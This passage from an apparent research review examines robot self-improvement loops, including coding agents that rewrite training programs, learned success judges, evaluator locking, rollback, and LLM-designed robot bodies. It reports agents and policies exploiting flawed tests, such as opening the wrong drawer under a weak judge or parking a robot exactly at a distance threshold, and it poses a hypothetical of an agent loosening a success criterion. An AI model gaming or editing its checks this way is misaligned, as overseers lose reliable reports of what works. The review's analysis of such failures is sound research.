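Only the block-pushing robots came close to practising alone in the physical world. Their operator shuffled the blocks every few minutes and stepped in when one fell off the table.

### Forgetting

According to the survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), practice on robots depends on retraining that preserves the model's general abilities and on a reliable check of success, neither of which is easy to achieve.

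A policy that trains only on new experience can lose old skills, because nothing in the new data reinforces them. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy that succeeded 90.8% of the time on ten simulated tasks, then learned some new ones from expert demonstrations. It reached 93% on the new tasks but fell to 16.6% on the old ones, failing completely at six of them. In *RECALL* (2026), training only on recoveries from mistakes had a similar effect, even though the policy needed to learn those recoveries. Mixing in old data preserved the earlier skills. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also found severe forgetting with data from real robots.

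Other results are more encouraging. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large pretrained policies forget much less than smaller ones trained from scratch. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), large policies learned one task after another with little forgetting when trained by reinforcement learning, but forgot heavily when trained by imitation. A plausible reason is that imitation pushes the policy towards recorded actions even if it was unlikely to choose them, while reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of actions the policy already takes. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on the training method and the mix of data, rather than being an inevitable result of practice.

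The main experiments take precautions against the gradual drift that could result from repeatedly training the latest version of a model. Amin and colleagues keep all the data they have collected for a task and restart from the original pretrained model in every round. Each new version therefore learns from its predecessors' experience but does not inherit their weights. The result is usually a specialist in one task, and a test of laundry folding would not show whether practicing it had made the robot worse at making espresso.

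### Mistaken success

Replacing the human judge is difficult. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 vision-language models could tell if a robot had succeeded, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, and guessing gives 0.5. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer that the robot had succeeded.

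Automatic judging is least trustworthy for a weak policy, which has the most to gain from practice. Suppose an arm seats 20 pins in 100 attempts, and a judge is right 77% of the time about both successes and failures. The judge accepts about 15 of the 20 successes but also about 18 of the 80 failures, so more than half of the examples it labels successful are failures. With a 60% judge, the share is nearly three quarters. If the arm already seats 80 pins, the 77% judge accepts about 62 successes and only about 5 failures.

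Results on other recordings are better. In *TOPReward* (2026), a model with no special training as a judge scored 0.965 across 279 attempts on a measure of how well it ranks successes above failures (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But a judge that does well on average can still misjudge particular kinds of attempts, and a robot tends to find these as it practices.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with a learned judge called Robometer supplying the reward. Robometer scored a respectable 0.85 at telling successes from failures overall. Most failures, though, were attempts that got nowhere, which are easy to recognise. When the robot opened the wrong drawer, Robometer could barely tell this from a success (0.54). Training in simulation raised the success rate by 10.2 points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by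 10.9. The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Practice with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Practice with the simulator's true outcome | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The Robometer policy looked acceptable by success rate alone, but it also tried the wrong drawer. To fix this, the team edited the video before judging it, putting every object that the instruction did not mention back in its starting place. Attempts at the wrong drawer then received no reward, and the wrong-drawer rate on the real arm was 10.8%.

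Judges also err in the other direction. In *RoboReward* (2026), a leading robotics model gave 2 out of 5 to an arm that had pulled a drawer open, and full marks in another case where a toy monkey was still hanging above the towel it should have been placed on. Low scores for successes slow learning, and high scores for failures teach the wrong behaviour. When *SOLE-R1* (2026) used such models as the only source of reward, the general-purpose ones erred mainly by scoring failures too highly. Guo and colleagues' judge also initially passed 8 of 18 failures, so they trained it on human labels and accepted an attempt only when the judge's estimated probability of success was above 0.8.

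### Levelling off

Gains from practice usually shrink from one round to the next. VLAW's success rate rose 28.4 percentage points in the first round and 12.4 in the second, partly because a robot that already succeeds 74% of the time has less room to improve. Further progress may also not show up in the success rate. In π∗0.6, the success rate for folding T-shirts passed 90% after one round, and the second round mainly made the folding faster.

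Some loops, however, stop improving well short of perfect performance. In *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (2025), a simulated system gained little after the fifth of ten rounds. The researchers suspect that it had settled on one strategy per task and kept collecting similar experience. Ghasemipour and colleagues even saw success rates fall when they continued training past the peak, perhaps because the policy had begun to exploit flaws in its learned reward.

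Improvement depends partly on which policy collects the training data. Wang and colleagues compared a loop in which each improved policy collected the next batch of data with one in which the original policy collected all of it. Both loops used the same training program throughout. The loop that relied on the original policy levelled off early, and after twelve rounds it was 7.3 to 8.6 points behind on new object placements.

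### Why practice alone is not recursion

Wang and colleagues call this effect data recursion. It is a real form of compounding, but the program that turns experience into a new policy stays the same from round one to round twelve. Evidence of recursive self-improvement would require a matched comparison between improvement procedures, and there is only one here, so even a perfect run of practice could not provide that evidence.

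The experiments do show that real robots can adapt by learning. Separate groups obtained large gains on different tasks and machines, and the better-controlled comparisons rule out the possibility that any additional data would have worked as well. In every case, the robot started with a policy that people had trained on demonstrations and that already succeeded some of the time. People also did much of the work between attempts. π∗0.6 and VLAW would probably remain at L0 on Zhou and colleagues' scale because people judged their attempts on real robots.

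VLAW comes closest to changing the improvement procedure itself, because its world model is part of that procedure and becomes more accurate as the robot practises. But under Zhou and colleagues' rules, retraining the model by a fixed recipe does not count as a change of procedure. An experiment could still test whether the more accurate model makes later improvement more effective, by giving the same policy to the early and late versions and comparing the results. Guo and colleagues showed that the model's predictions improved, but did not report that comparison.

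People made the largest changes in how these robots learn. They replaced filtering with value estimates, added imagined practice and came up with the idea of using a coach. In another part of their experiments, Wang and colleagues gave some of the work of improving the learning method to a language model, which could read the records of past rounds and change the training program.

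## Experiments in which coding agents revise how robots are trained

Researchers had already let language models rewrite part of the training method before 2026. *Eureka* (2023) describes a system that rewrites only the reward. People supply a description of the task, the simulator's code and a fitness function, which measures what they actually want, such as how often the pin ends up in the hole. A language model writes several candidate reward functions. Eureka scores each one with the fitness function, then adds the best candidate, its score and some feedback to the prompt for the next attempt. After a set number of rounds, it returns the best reward it has found.

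The reward is used to train the arm, and the fitness function is used to compare candidates. An untrained arm almost never seats a pin, so it would learn very little from a score that counts only seated pins. A reward can also give credit for bringing the tip closer to the hole or lining it up. A badly written reward does limited damage, because the fitness function still determines which candidate wins, and the language model cannot edit it.

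Under Zhou and colleagues' rules, reward code is part of the improvement procedure, so Eureka revises how robots learn. But the search that produces the revisions never changes, and it depends on a simulator that can run thousands of attempts a minute. Xiao and colleagues note that even a follow-up system aimed at real robots made all its revisions in simulation before moving to hardware.

### Coding agents on real robots

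In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues' ENPIRE moved the search onto real robots and let coding agents edit the whole training program. Agents can't run experiments unattended without tools that reset the scene, stop dangerous movements and judge the result. In ENPIRE, agents first build these tools with human help, then use them to improve policies on their own.

When agents build a success check, people specify how accurate and how fast it must be. One agent wrote a check for whether a zip tie is fastened. It looks for the strap in the head of the tie from two camera angles and takes under 150 milliseconds. The agent could study the check's mistakes on a test set, but it couldn't train on that set or change the scoring.

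To reset the scene for the graphics card task, the robot has to find the motherboard, grip the card, confirm the grip from the motor torque, pull the card out and carry it to a parking position. Resets leave the robot just before the hardest part of a task, for example with a pin already above the hole, so that it mostly practices that part. Safety limits confine the arms to a region large enough for the task, and the attempt ends as a failure if they leave it. A separate cap on grip force should make the robot stall on a bad contact rather than break something.

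In the second stage, these tools all stayed fixed. Xiao and colleagues used up to eight identical stations, each with two arms, cameras, a computer and its own coding agent. The agents were instructed to reach 100% success over 50 consecutive episodes. They shared their work through Git, a system for tracking software versions, and could copy a change that had worked at another station without asking anyone.

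The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), inserting pins, inserting graphics cards and cutting a zip tie. Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99%, but they count an episode as a success if the robot finishes within eight retries. If every attempt were independent, a robot that succeeded only 40% of the time would still finish 99% of episodes, given a first try and eight retries. The attempts aren't independent, because the policy can react to what went wrong. Xiao and colleagues reasonably argue that recovering from mistakes matters in real use, but a factory operator would also want to know the first-try rate.

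In the Push-T task, two of the three agents failed on the real robot after succeeding in simulation. The agents wrote ordinary control programs and did not train neural networks. In simulation, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Moonshot's Kimi Code took about twice as long. Xiao and colleagues attribute the real-world failures to friction, robot dynamics and block movements that vary between trials and between machines. For the later tasks, they encouraged agents to combine control programs with learning.

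Pin insertion went better, and the agents reached their goal sooner than a leading human-in-the-loop method. A few ideas accounted for most of the progress. The extra training term added 10.8 percentage points, a correction to the controller added 1.3, and a new batch size added 0.9. These figures are increases in the team's best score over time, not controlled comparisons. The agents could reuse data and trained models from earlier ideas, so some of the 10.8 points may have come from that earlier work.

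Adding stations made the search faster but much less efficient. Going from one station to eight cut the time for Push-T from about five hours to two, and for pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The search was therefore roughly two and a half times as fast with eight times the equipment, and the total station time for Push-T rose from about 5 hours to 16. Each robot was used less as the team grew. Robots stand idle while agents read logs, write code or wait for the language model, and agents in a larger team also spend more time reading each other's work. The number of tokens (the chunks of text a language model processes) needed to reach a successful policy rose much faster than the time fell.

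ENPIRE's agents can change far more of the improvement procedure than Eureka can, since training code can contain any learning method. But the policy that learns to seat pins does not help write that code. As Han and colleagues put it, a robot that grasps more reliably does not gain a way to edit a training script. A program that improves other programs can sometimes work on itself, but in ENPIRE a commercial language model makes the improvements, and nothing the robots did improved that model.

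### Lessons carried to new tasks

The agents in ENPIRE carried notes from a pin insertion task to a second task involving graphics cards. The second task began in a fresh session with these notes but no recordings, logs or trained models from the first, so anything that carried over had to do so as text. Because only a training agent reads the notes, they are part of the improvement procedure. This may be the most interesting result in ENPIRE, since it could show that procedure getting better through use.

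There was no comparison run without the notes, however, so other explanations remain possible. The agents had internet access and might have found the same methods in published research. Some of the notes may also have been about the equipment. A correction to the motor controller, for example, would help with any task at these stations, even if the agents had learned nothing about how to do research. Even a clear benefit might not count as a gain across tasks under Zhou and colleagues' rules, because both tasks consist of a grasp followed by an insertion.

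Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, ran the missing kind of comparison in simulation. Their coding agent writes programs that control the robot directly, so there is no policy to train. When a program fails, the agent checks a record of each step to find the fault. In one case the robot could see a radio on a table but never reached it, because every position it tried to drive to was too close to the table's edge. The agent added a routine that approaches from other angles. A lesson like this enters a shared library only after a second agent has independently repeated the success. It is stored as a short note on how to recognise the failure, when the fix applies and what to do.

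The researchers built libraries from 0, 25, 50 and 90 short household tasks. The agent then wrote one program for each of 20 longer tasks, with no chance to debug it. Average success rose from 4.7% with the empty library to 13.7%, 21.5% and 30.5% as the library grew. The language model and the tools stayed the same, so the larger library is the most likely explanation for the improvement.

Each task had 50 test layouts but only one program, so this is closer to 20 trials than to 1,000. The number of programs that worked on at least one layout rose from 2 to 10. A larger library of notes did not always help. For one task involving soup and tomato sauce, success was 78% with no library, 2% with the 50-task library and 70% with the full one. Some of that variation is probably luck in which program the agent wrote, but Lu and colleagues also warn that old notes can mislead.

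The researchers also tried three notes from simulation on a real two-armed robot. With the relevant note, the agent's program lifted a soda can in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 13 without it, and the agent used about a tenth as many tokens. Opening and pushing a drawer worked in 11 of 20 trials with the note, while the agent without it never produced a working program. Placing a bowl on a plate worked every time with or without the note.

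ASPIRE shows gains on new sequences of skills, but it uses fixed, human-designed methods to diagnose faults, search for repairs and decide which notes to admit. That corresponds to L3 on Zhou and colleagues' scale. ENPIRE's agents, by contrast, change the training method itself, though its pin experiment measures gains only on the task the agents were working on.

ASPIRE also shows how much success depends on the language model. On one set of ten tasks, starting with an empty library, success ranged from 15% with the weakest model to 99% with Claude Opus 5.5. This effect was far larger than that of the notes from 90 tasks in the transfer test. A robot system that receives a better language model every few months could improve very quickly and appear to be recursively improving itself, even though the improvement came from the company that trained the model.

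### Improving the policy and the harness together

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboEvo²*, published in November, combine program repair with policy training and call the result recursive. One round goes as follows:

1. The current policy attempts a batch of tasks, and a checker separates successes from failures.
2. For each failure, a coding agent tries three kinds of repair in parallel. It can use programmed skills alone, use them with a demonstration to consult, or mix them with calls to the policy. Where possible it starts from the moment of failure, which the system restores by replaying the recorded actions.
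3. The system keeps the smoothest repair that works and merges compatible repairs into the harness, as new skills, notes or rules about when to call the policy.
4. The policy trains on its own successes and on the repairs, with extra weight on tasks it does badly.
5. The old and new versions attempt the same development tasks, and an update survives only if it raises the success rate.

The fourth step also makes use of the failures. Suppose the arm jams a pin, and the agent finds a movement from the same position that seats it. Training compares the two movements through the policy's loss, which is low for movements the policy is likely to produce. Write δ⁺ for the change in loss on the repaired movement since the start of the round, and δ⁻ for the change on the failed one. The difference is

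Δ = δ⁺ − δ⁻

and the penalty is (max(Δ, −m) + m)², where m is a target margin, set to 1 in the main experiment. If the loss on the good movement has fallen by 0.4 and the loss on the bad one has risen by 0.3, then Δ is −0.7. That is 0.3 short of the margin, so the penalty is 0.09. Once Δ reaches −1 the penalty vanishes and there is no further pressure to separate the two.

A second penalty applies if the loss on the good movement rises, or if the loss on the bad one rises by more than 0.3. This prevents training from improving the comparison just by making the bad movement extremely unlikely. After one round, a policy trained only to imitate successes reached 20.1%. Adding the first penalty raised this to 29.9%, and adding both raised it to 32.1%.

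The main test was LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated household tasks with moved objects or altered goals. Over eight rounds, the policy's success rate rose from 11.0% to 84.1% on its own and from 30.4% to 90.5% with help from the harness. Three full runs gave similar results, with the policy alone finishing between 82.1% and 84.9%. On a second benchmark, 2,500 human-supplied demonstrations plus 5,000 attempts the system collected itself gave a success rate of 77.5%, about the same as 27,500 demonstrations (76.8%).

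Most informative for the question of recursion is an ablation, a test that removes part of a system to see what it contributes. Liu and colleagues froze the harness and let only the policy improve:

| Policy's success on its own | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness frozen | 11.0% | 22.3% | 28.5% | 33.6% |
| Harness also improves | 11.0% | 32.1% | 42.8% | 52.3% |

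Improving both is clearly better. The full version gained 21.1, 10.7 and 9.5 points in the three rounds, compared with 11.3, 6.2 and 5.1 with a frozen harness. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the evolving harness provides increasingly effective supervision, because the lead widens each round. The results don't really support that, since a steady advantage would also widen the lead, and the full version gained 1.7 to 1.9 times as much in each round, with no upward trend.

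The cost of the coding agent fell from $431 to $99 per round, presumably because there were fewer failures left to repair. But the cost per percentage point of improvement in the policy rose from about $20 in the first round to about $80 in the last, so the lower cost per round is not evidence that improvement was getting easier. The failures left in the later rounds may have been the harder ones.

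The loop mostly repeats a fixed improvement procedure. The policy, skills and calling rules are all used during ordinary tasks, so they count as the robot's models and harness rather than as part of the improvement procedure. The three repair routes, the smoothness rule, the penalties and the rule for keeping updates are the same in round eight as in round one. The memory is arguably an exception, because it holds advice on repairs that the agent consults when it makes the next one. Giving the agent the same failures with the early memory and again with the late one could show whether this advice makes it better at repairs, but Liu and colleagues do not report such a test.

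Their real-robot experiment used a Unitree G1-D, which has two seven-jointed arms, on four tasks such as stacking bowls and putting a toy in a drawer. The harness came from simulation and succeeded in 47.5% of trials. With its help the robot collected 120 successful demonstrations, and a policy trained on them succeeded in 34 of 40 trials, compared with 32 for a policy trained on 200 human demonstrations. The difference is well within chance, but the similar results suggest that the robot's demonstrations were about as useful as people's. The policy and harness together succeeded in 38. After each failure, an operator had to return the scene to its state before the failure, and the physical test did not repeat the eight-round loop.

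*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* goes further than RoboEvo², though only in simulation. Its system could rewrite the "method text", which contains a language model's instructions for improving the robot's harness. On the first attempt, the system filled this text with operating instructions for its particular arm. The researchers then added a rule that the method must make sense for any robot, and one later rewrite passed the tests. In a matched comparison with three fresh runs of each method, the rewritten method produced better harnesses on average, but three runs were too few to rule out chance.

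### Deciding which updates to keep

Each of these systems needs a test for accepting changes, and an agent that can edit the test can also corrupt the training of later policies. Suppose a pin counts as seated at a depth of 10 mm, and a coding agent changes this to 8 mm. The next policy then trains on partly seated pins labelled as successes, and the altered test approves that policy too. If the agent loosened a limit on contact force, the system could approve updates that are more dangerous as well as worse. Zhou and colleagues therefore prevent the improvement procedure from changing either the evaluator or the safety rules.

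Locking the test is necessary, but an agent can exploit a flaw in a test without editing it. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) ran coding agents for 123 rounds on a simulated kitchen robot whose main task was to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. The agents could rewrite the robot's skills and install new perception models, but only people could change the tests. One test accepted any position within a certain distance of an object, and the agents learned to park the robot exactly at that distance. The agents' changes kept passing the tests, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

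People had to make about two repairs to the tests and their surroundings for every agent change that was accepted. One test gave the wrong cause for a failure. Once people corrected it to report that the target was out of view, the agent built a working search skill, so it was capable enough when the feedback was right. Wang acknowledges that this is one long run rather than a controlled study, but it suggests that people need to keep repairing an evaluator as well as protecting it.

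Even a protected evaluator becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a system tries hundreds of changes and keeps whatever scores best, it gradually fits itself to the evaluator's particular tasks, even without access to them. Zhou and colleagues recommend reserving some tests for the final assessment or correcting the statistics for repeated use.

Some hazards need fixed limits because agents cannot discover them through learning. In the experiment on rewriting the method text, the arm touched the table in seven held-out episodes, all with improved harnesses. A part of the finger 12 mm below the tip caused every contact. The agent's tools reported only the tip's position, so the agent could not discover the problem, and in six of the seven episodes it had sent the tip to a height of exactly 12 mm. The researchers conclude that the software that moves the arm must enforce the clearance.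 They had also set a safety criterion before comparing the original and rewritten methods. The rewritten method had a higher average score but failed the criterion, with two contacts against none for the original.

ENPIRE's workspace and grip limits apply the same principle to real hardware. They make good engineering sense, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure how much damage the limits prevented, and it would be unreasonable to expect a comparison with them switched off.

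A regression test checks that an update has not broken something that used to work. RoboEvo² keeps a change to a skill only if the complete task succeeds and earlier successes that used the skill still succeed. Another of its ablations shows why such checks matter. When Liu and colleagues removed a training penalty that protects old skills, the final score on the target benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, barely changed (from 84.1% to 84.3%), but success on the original, unaltered tasks fell from 92.5% to 72.0%.

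Regression tests can only catch failures in the situations they cover. Wang's agents produced a fix for finding the top shelf that passed every test in round 36, but it stopped working as the robot's programs and viewpoints changed. Lu and colleagues check each note once, when it enters the library, and recommend checking again as the library grows. Repeating the checks is easy in simulation, but on a real arm, retesting 50 skills 20 times each, at half a minute per trial, would take more than eight hours per update.

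If a bad update gets through anyway, the system can go back to the previous version. RoboEvo² keeps the old policy and harness for this reason. Luo and colleagues count reversibility as an advantage of digital systems, but reverting a robot restores only its program. It can't undo an injury to a person or damage to the robot. If the rejected version bent one of the robot's fingers, the old policy now controls a slightly different machine, and its earlier test results may no longer apply.

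Rollback also comes too late because the system has to try an update before it can reject it. Zhou and colleagues point out that the risk from these trials adds up. If each round carries at most a 0.1% chance of a serious accident, the only general guarantee for 123 rounds, including those that end in rejection, is that the total chance is at most 12.3%. Even that bound assumes that the 0.1% limit holds as the robot and its training method change.

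For this reason they treat accepting an update and releasing it onto hardware as separate decisions, and a release covers only specified conditions. In their review, they found evidence for many individual safeguards, such as filters that block unsafe actions and backup controllers that take over, but little evidence on whether those safeguards still work after a system has repeatedly revised how it improves itself.

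## Experiments in designing and testing new robot bodies

The coding agents in ENPIRE could rewrite almost everything about how an arm learned, but they had to use the arms people had installed. Programs have designed robot bodies since the 1990s, and some now do so in seconds. Researchers still have to build a body to find out whether it works outside the simulator, and few experiments have done that more than a handful of times.

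### Evolved bodies

*Evolved Virtual Creatures*, by the computer artist Karl Sims, describes an early system, from 1994, that bred simulated animals. A supercomputer evolved several hundred creatures at a time, scoring each on a task such as swimming. Each creature's genes specified both its body and the neural circuit that drove its muscles. Over many rounds, the search produced creatures that could swim, walk, jump or compete for a green cube. Sims supplied the simulated physics, the genetic language and the scoring for each task. The creatures existed only in the simulator, and Sims warned that evolution would inevitably exploit any bug in it.

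*Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (Lipson and Pollack, 2000) describes physical robots built from designs evolved in simulation. The robots had no sensors. Their building blocks were bars, motors that lengthen or shorten a bar, and artificial neurons. Evolution began with 200 empty designs, and each design's score was how far its centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural network. Usually nothing moved for several tens of generations, because a network with a varying output first had to arise and connect to a motor. A run took 300 to 600 generations and about 100,000 evaluations, and a typical machine had around 20 building blocks.

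A second program turned the winning designs, which were only points and lines, into solid shapes with standard joints and motor mounts. A commercial 3D printer then made each body in one piece, with the balls of the joints already inside their sockets, in 12 to 22 hours. People snapped in the motors, and had earlier chosen the building blocks and written the simulated physics. Lipson and Pollack call the system "a primitive replicating robot", which overstates what it did, since it did not make its own printer, motors or chips, and the finished robots did not help make others.

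They built three robots and compared the distances, after correcting for the smaller size of the printed versions:

| Robot | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm |

All three robots moved as the simulation predicted, but two covered well under half the predicted distance. Their limbs slipped because the simulated friction was unrealistic. The robot with the lowest simulated score went farthest on a real surface.

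### Simulator exploitation

Simulator exploitation happens when a search settles on designs that score well because of errors in the simulator, and it can happen with an ordinary search and an ordinary simulator. In a hypothetical example, 100 designs would all really travel 30 cm, but each simulated distance has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The best design will appear to travel about 55 cm. Searching 10,000 such designs will raise the top score to nearly 70 cm, although the winner is still no better than the rest.

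Simulator errors are worse than random ones because they follow a pattern. If the simulated floor grips too well, designs that push hard against it will score best and be used to produce the next generation. A search that changes the body can also exploit more errors than one that only trains a control policy for a fixed arm, because it can find shapes that benefit from errors the arm would never encounter.

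Lipson and Pollack concluded that the evolutionary process would eventually need feedback from how the robots it produced performed in the real world. Physical trials are slow, however, and much of the later progress was in speeding up the simulated search.

### Design by gradient

Most of the random changes in an evolutionary search make a design worse, so most of the computing goes into dead ends. A gradient-based method calculates which way to change the design. If v is the robot's speed and θ is the list of numbers that describe its body, the simplest version of the rule is

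θ_new = θ + η · ∂v/∂θ

where η sets the size of the step. The derivative ∂v/∂θ states, for every number in the list, how much the speed would rise if that number rose slightly. Calculating it requires a differentiable simulator, one in which every step from body shape to final speed is a smooth function, so that the program can trace a change in speed back to its causes.

Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automatic design of robots*, used this approach on a soft rectangular body seen from the side, 20 cm by 14 cm, with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. The design is described by 320 numbers, which give the position and size of each hole and the position of each muscle patch. The gradient method can work out the effect of every number from one simulation and one backward pass through it, while a trial-and-error search that changed one number at a time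 would need hundreds of simulations. After ten simulations, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop, the first design had gone from barely moving to travelling half a body length per second. The average across 100 random starts was 0.45 body lengths per second.

The program had merged and shifted the holes to leave gaps between two or three backward-slanting legs, although the score had no term for legs. The body and muscles had to change together, because changing only the shape, with the muscles left in their random positions, gave an average of only 0.31 body lengths per second, and changing only the muscles gave 0.08.

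Matthews and colleagues state that their method dominates evolutionary design, but they base this on a narrow comparison. With a budget of ten simulations, an evolutionary search has not finished testing its first population, so it only picks the best of ten random bodies. This supports the claim about speed but doesn't show which method would find the better robot given a day. Gradient methods improve whatever they start with and can stop at a design that no small change would improve, while evolution can make jumps. Many engineering choices require jumps, such as changing a wheel to a leg or a gear with 12 teeth to one with 13. The team also acknowledge that their way of moving holes and muscles may not carry over to metals and rotary motors.

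People did all the manufacturing. They printed moulds, cast the robot in silicone in two halves, glued them together and connected the muscle to an external air supply. To match the friction in the simulator, they coated the robot and the floor with cornstarch, and they usually ran it between two rails to keep it straight. The robot (six runs) moved significantly farther than an unoptimised one (five runs). This is good evidence that the design kept some of its advantage in reality, at least on a prepared surface.

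### Language models as designers

Neither method starts with any knowledge of machines, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about levers, gears and legs. *Text2Robot* (Ringel, Charlick and colleagues, 2024) uses a related model that turns a short description such as "frog" into a 3D shape. Software then cuts the shape into body and legs, makes room for motors, and evolves the result while training it to walk. Going from words to a printed robot can take just a day. In simulation, the generated shapes were much better starting points than four-legged bodies from an older rule-based generator. But people fixed the number of legs at four and motors at eight, and they threw out shapes that were lopsided or in pieces.

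A robot design can look right and still not work. In *RobotDesignGPT*, Sontakke, Kumar and Ha (2026) asked 44 people to rate how closely a model's designs resembled particular animals. Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026) set a harder test in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*. They asked GPT-5.5 to choose parts from catalogues for a small quadcopter and a line-following robot, then checked its choices against an explicit engineering model with dozens of constraints. None of the 30 designs it produced directly could be verified as feasible. Some might still have worked, since the engineering model was a set of equations that people had refined and could be wrong. Wilhelm and colleagues recommend having the language model draft those equations, so that an engineer can inspect them before a conventional optimiser picks the parts.

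Another remedy is to give the model feedback on its mistakes. In *Bridging Language and Physics*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) applied this to continuum robots, which bend along their length like an elephant's trunk when motors pull on tendons. When they simply asked GPT-5 for complete designs, almost none could run in the simulator. They then built a loop in which one copy of the model proposes concepts, another writes the design file, the simulator tests it for faults such as parts that collide or motors that have no effect, and a third copy criticises the design. After up to eight revisions, 96.2% of designs were valid.

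A design can be valid and still fail at its task. Across 14 tasks, with 15 designs for each, only about 27% of the designs succeeded after training. The success rate was nearly 79% for pushing a button, about 7% for opening drawers and zero for brushing a wall with controlled force. The failures may be partly due to the loop, which gives feedback on whether a design is physically stable but not on how well the robot does the job.

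Chen and colleagues then picked three of the best designs, all for catching or grasping objects, and people printed and assembled them. The robots moved much as they had in simulation and performed their tasks, but the team compared them by eye and did not count successes and failures. It took people to notice that other high-scoring designs exploited the simulator and could not have worked as real machines. Some had tendons that passed straight through parts of the body, and some had motors far more powerful for their size than almost any real motor.

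### A designer that keeps notes

All these systems start each new design job from scratch. *When Search Becomes Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026), however, presents *Auto-Robotist*, which keeps a library of lessons from earlier searches. It designs flat simulated robots on a grid, where each cell is empty, rigid, soft, or a muscle that stretches sideways or up and down. Each lesson has a name, such as "portal frame" for a load-bearing arch around the muscles, along with rules about what helps or fails and the tests that support them. In each generation, a language model with fixed weights edits good bodies using these lessons, while random mutation supplies two fifths of the candidates.

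On a 5 × 5 grid, starting with an empty library, the system beat a genetic algorithm (a standard evolutionary search) on average in all seven tasks, though by 0.04 points or less in four of them. The system then used the library on a 10 × 10 grid. When it also had a picture of the best small body, it won six tasks and tied one. With the library alone, it won three and narrowly lost four.

The biggest gain was in carrying an object, where the score was 7.22, compared with 1.38 for the genetic algorithm. That baseline was unusually weak, however. An enlarged version of the genetic algorithm's best 5 × 5 body would have scored 3.41.

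The comparison can't establish that the system gets better at designing, because the genetic algorithm lacks the language model as well as the library. Testing that would require running the same system on the large grid with an empty library. The 250 to 750 evaluations used to build each library should also count towards the system's total. Since nobody built any of these robots, some of the lessons may apply only in the simulator.

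### RoboBuilder's parts, obstacles and agents

*RoboBuilder*, published in November 2026, physically tested many more language-model designs. Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a box of toy-brick parts and a set of obstacles, then built every design that passed a crossing test in simulation.

The box held about 3,000 pieces of 132 types, including beams, axles, gears, chains, wheels and ten motors. The robots had no sensors and followed timed lists of motor commands, so they could not react if a wheel slipped. An agent that failed with standard parts could design one part for 3D printing and use up to four copies of it. Software rejected any design with overlapping parts, gears that did not mesh, or more pieces than the box contained.

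The ten obstacles were a ramp, a wall, steps, a gap, a gap with a drop, a narrow bridge, a rope, round bumps, a seesaw and a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each had three difficulty levels, with tighter time limits at the higher levels. To pass in simulation, a robot had to reach the goal and stay upright for five seconds in three runs. One run was normal, one started a millimetre to the side and one started 50 milliseconds late.

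Agents had 30 simulations to find a robot that crossed an obstacle, and 30 more with the printed part if they failed. They then had 50 simulations to make the robot as light as possible and 50 to make it as fast as possible. In a separate task, agents had 300 simulations to design one robot for all ten obstacles at the easiest level.

The four agents tested were Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each tried every task once, for a total of 40 attempts per level. With the printed part allowed, they passed 98% of attempts at level 1, 70% at level 2 and 48% at level 3. The printed part helped most on the hardest courses, where it raised the number of passes from 13 to 19.

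For comparison, the researchers ran a random search and a genetic algorithm over the same set of parts. Neither passed any task in 30 simulations. With 300 simulations each at level 1, they passed 3 of 20. The two methods produced vehicles on wheels or treads, while the agents also designed legs, cord-gripping trolleys and wheels with spokes but no rims.

This is a large difference, but 30 simulations is only about five generations for a genetic algorithm with a population of six. Lipson and Pollack needed around 100,000 evaluations to produce a machine that crawls. So the result supports a claim about efficiency, and Nehme and colleagues acknowledge that their search was not the strongest possible.

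The agents' advantage seems to come from what they know at the start. Opus 5.5, the most successful, passed with its first idea in 57% of its runs. Agents changed the basic concept in only about 4% of steps between simulations, and those that tried more ideas were no more likely to succeed. But prior knowledge was not enough by itself, since a model given a single request and no simulator to test against passed at most 2 of 30 tasks.

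### From the simulator to the real course

Before the main experiment, agents produced 22 designs, 15 of which passed tests in the first simulator, which used public data about the parts. People built those 15 and ran them 44 times, but none crossed its real course. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart, gears came out of mesh and loads shifted on slopes. The simulator had modelled toy bricks as much stronger and stickier than they are.

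Opus 5.5 then worked on improving the simulator. It asked for simple measurements, such as how far the course boards could be tilted before a brick slid. One measurement showed that a friction pin resists turning with about 4.5 newton-millimetres, not the 24.5 used in the simulator. The agent also compared films of the real runs with the simulated ones and added missing effects, such as joints that peel apart and batteries whose voltage drops under load. The new version correctly predicted 35 of 38 filmed runs, including 9 of 10 that the agent had not used for fitting. However, those ten runs influenced which changes were kept, so the later robots are a better test of the simulator.

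They did much better than the first batch. The table shows the progress of all 120 attempts from the simulator to the real course. The last column includes one round of redesign, which the researchers offered only at levels 1 and 2.

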